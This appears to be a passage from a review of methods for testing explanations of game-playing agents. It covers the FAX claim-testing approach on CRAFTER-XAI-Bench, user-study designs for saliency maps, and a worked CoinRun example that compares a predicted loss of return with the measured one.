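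Each of the 41 scenarios combines an agent, a situation and a question, such as why the agent is collecting wood or when it will sleep. The test works as follows:

1. A language model writes an answer.
2. An evaluator, also a language model, derives five predictions from the answer. Each one names a change to the situation and the action the agent should then take.
3. The benchmark makes each change and runs the agent.
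4. The answer's score is the share of predictions that match the agent's actual action.

The evaluator might write poor predictions, but it can't decide whether they are correct. The table compares several ways to produce the answer. The tools include SHAP, a search for changes that would alter the agent's action, and a way to edit the situation and rerun the agent.

| How the answer was produced | Correct predictions | Fluency |
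|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs without a language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus a test of each doubtful claim on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

FAX, the method in the last row, splits the draft into separate claims and tests them. If a draft says the agent made a pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove the iron from the situation and check whether the action changes. It then drops or rewrites the claims that fail. A general review of the draft hardly helped, so the gain came from testing the claims, not from rewriting the text.

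Even so, more than half of the predictions from FAX's answers were wrong. The comparison also favours FAX somewhat, because FAX checks its claims with the same kind of edits the benchmark uses for grading. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an answer with a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a broader strategy. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX scored only 0.28, though it still ranked first.

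A similar test used classifiers for diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, where random guessing would score 0.5. A language model without any tools scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX. The language model could apparently predict what the classifiers would do from general knowledge, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence that an explanation describes the particular model being explained.

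CRAFTER-XAI-Bench tests predictions of the agent's actions. To test claims about the return, the benchmark would have to let the agent keep playing after a change, and the evaluator would have to predict how much reward the agent then collects.

### Asking people to predict the agent

Kim and colleagues didn't test whether their explanations help people. Huber and colleagues list earlier studies that asked users about their understanding of agents, their trust and their satisfaction. They warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing a map looks. For example, most participants in the VisionMask study found its maps helpful, but that doesn't show they could predict what the agent would do.

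A better study would ask questions whose answers the researchers can check by running the agent. They could show two groups the same clips of a game, give saliency maps to only one group and ask everyone which of two objects would lower the agent's score more if it were hidden from the agent. They would then hide each object in turn and compare the agent's scores. If the group with maps answers correctly more often, the maps help. A third group could get maps from a random network, to check that the benefit doesn't come from just having something extra to look at.

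The hint-pixel study came close to this design because the researchers asked students what an agent relied on and knew the answer themselves, but it had no separate group without maps. Such a group matters because maps can also do harm, as two older kinds of map did in the chess study by Puri and colleagues.

### Predicting a loss and measuring it

The most direct test of a return attribution is to predict how much return the agent should lose without a feature, then hide the feature and measure the actual loss. CoinRun is a convenient example because Hilton and colleagues published the measurements, but the predictions here are invented.

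1. Name the quantity. Here it is the share of random levels the agent completes, and the feature stays hidden for the whole level.
2. Write down the predicted loss before running anything. Suppose an attribution predicts a loss of 0.30 without sight of the buzzsaws. Also decide how large an error is acceptable, such as 0.03.
3. Hide the feature in the environment. The simulator draws background in place of each buzzsaw, but the buzzsaw can still kill the agent.
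4. Run many levels with and without the change, using the same random seeds for both.
5. Compare the measured loss with the prediction.

The agent failed 0.73% of levels with visible buzzsaws and 32.35% with invisible ones, so the measured loss is 0.316. With 10,000 levels in each condition, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.307 to 0.326. The prediction of 0.30 is close enough. With only 100 levels, the interval would be 0.22 to 0.41, which is too wide to distinguish a loss of 0.30 from one of 0.25. Using the same levels for both conditions can narrow the interval, because differences in difficulty between levels largely cancel.

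Testing on more levels reduces the uncertainty about one trained agent. Another agent trained in the same way might rely on different features, so a claim about the training method requires testing several agents trained with different seeds.

The right prediction depends on the attribution method:

| Attribution | Prediction to test |
|---|---|
| A removal score of 3 | Hiding this feature alone lowers the return by 3 |
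| A mask that keeps the return | Hiding everything outside the mask leaves the return unchanged |
| Shapley values that add up to 5 | Hiding all the features lowers the return by 5 |
| A return gradient of 0.9 | Raising the reading by 0.01 raises the return by about 0.009 |

A correct attribution can look false if it is tested against the wrong prediction. For example, hiding one of the two cameras that share 5 points never loses exactly 2.5 points, its Shapley value. The test must also hide the features for as long as the attribution assumes. For SVERL's scores, that means hiding them in only one state.

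If the attribution came from hiding the feature in the same simulator, repeating the measurement checks little more than random error. A more demanding test uses new levels or replaces the feature's value differently, such as with a frozen reading instead of a zero.

Hiding a feature with a low score is also useful. In CoinRun, this could be a background decoration about the size of a buzzsaw. If hiding the decoration also lowers the return a lot, the altered picture is probably confusing the agent, or the attribution has missed something. If hiding a feature with a high score changes nothing, the agent may be using another feature instead, and hiding both together would test this.
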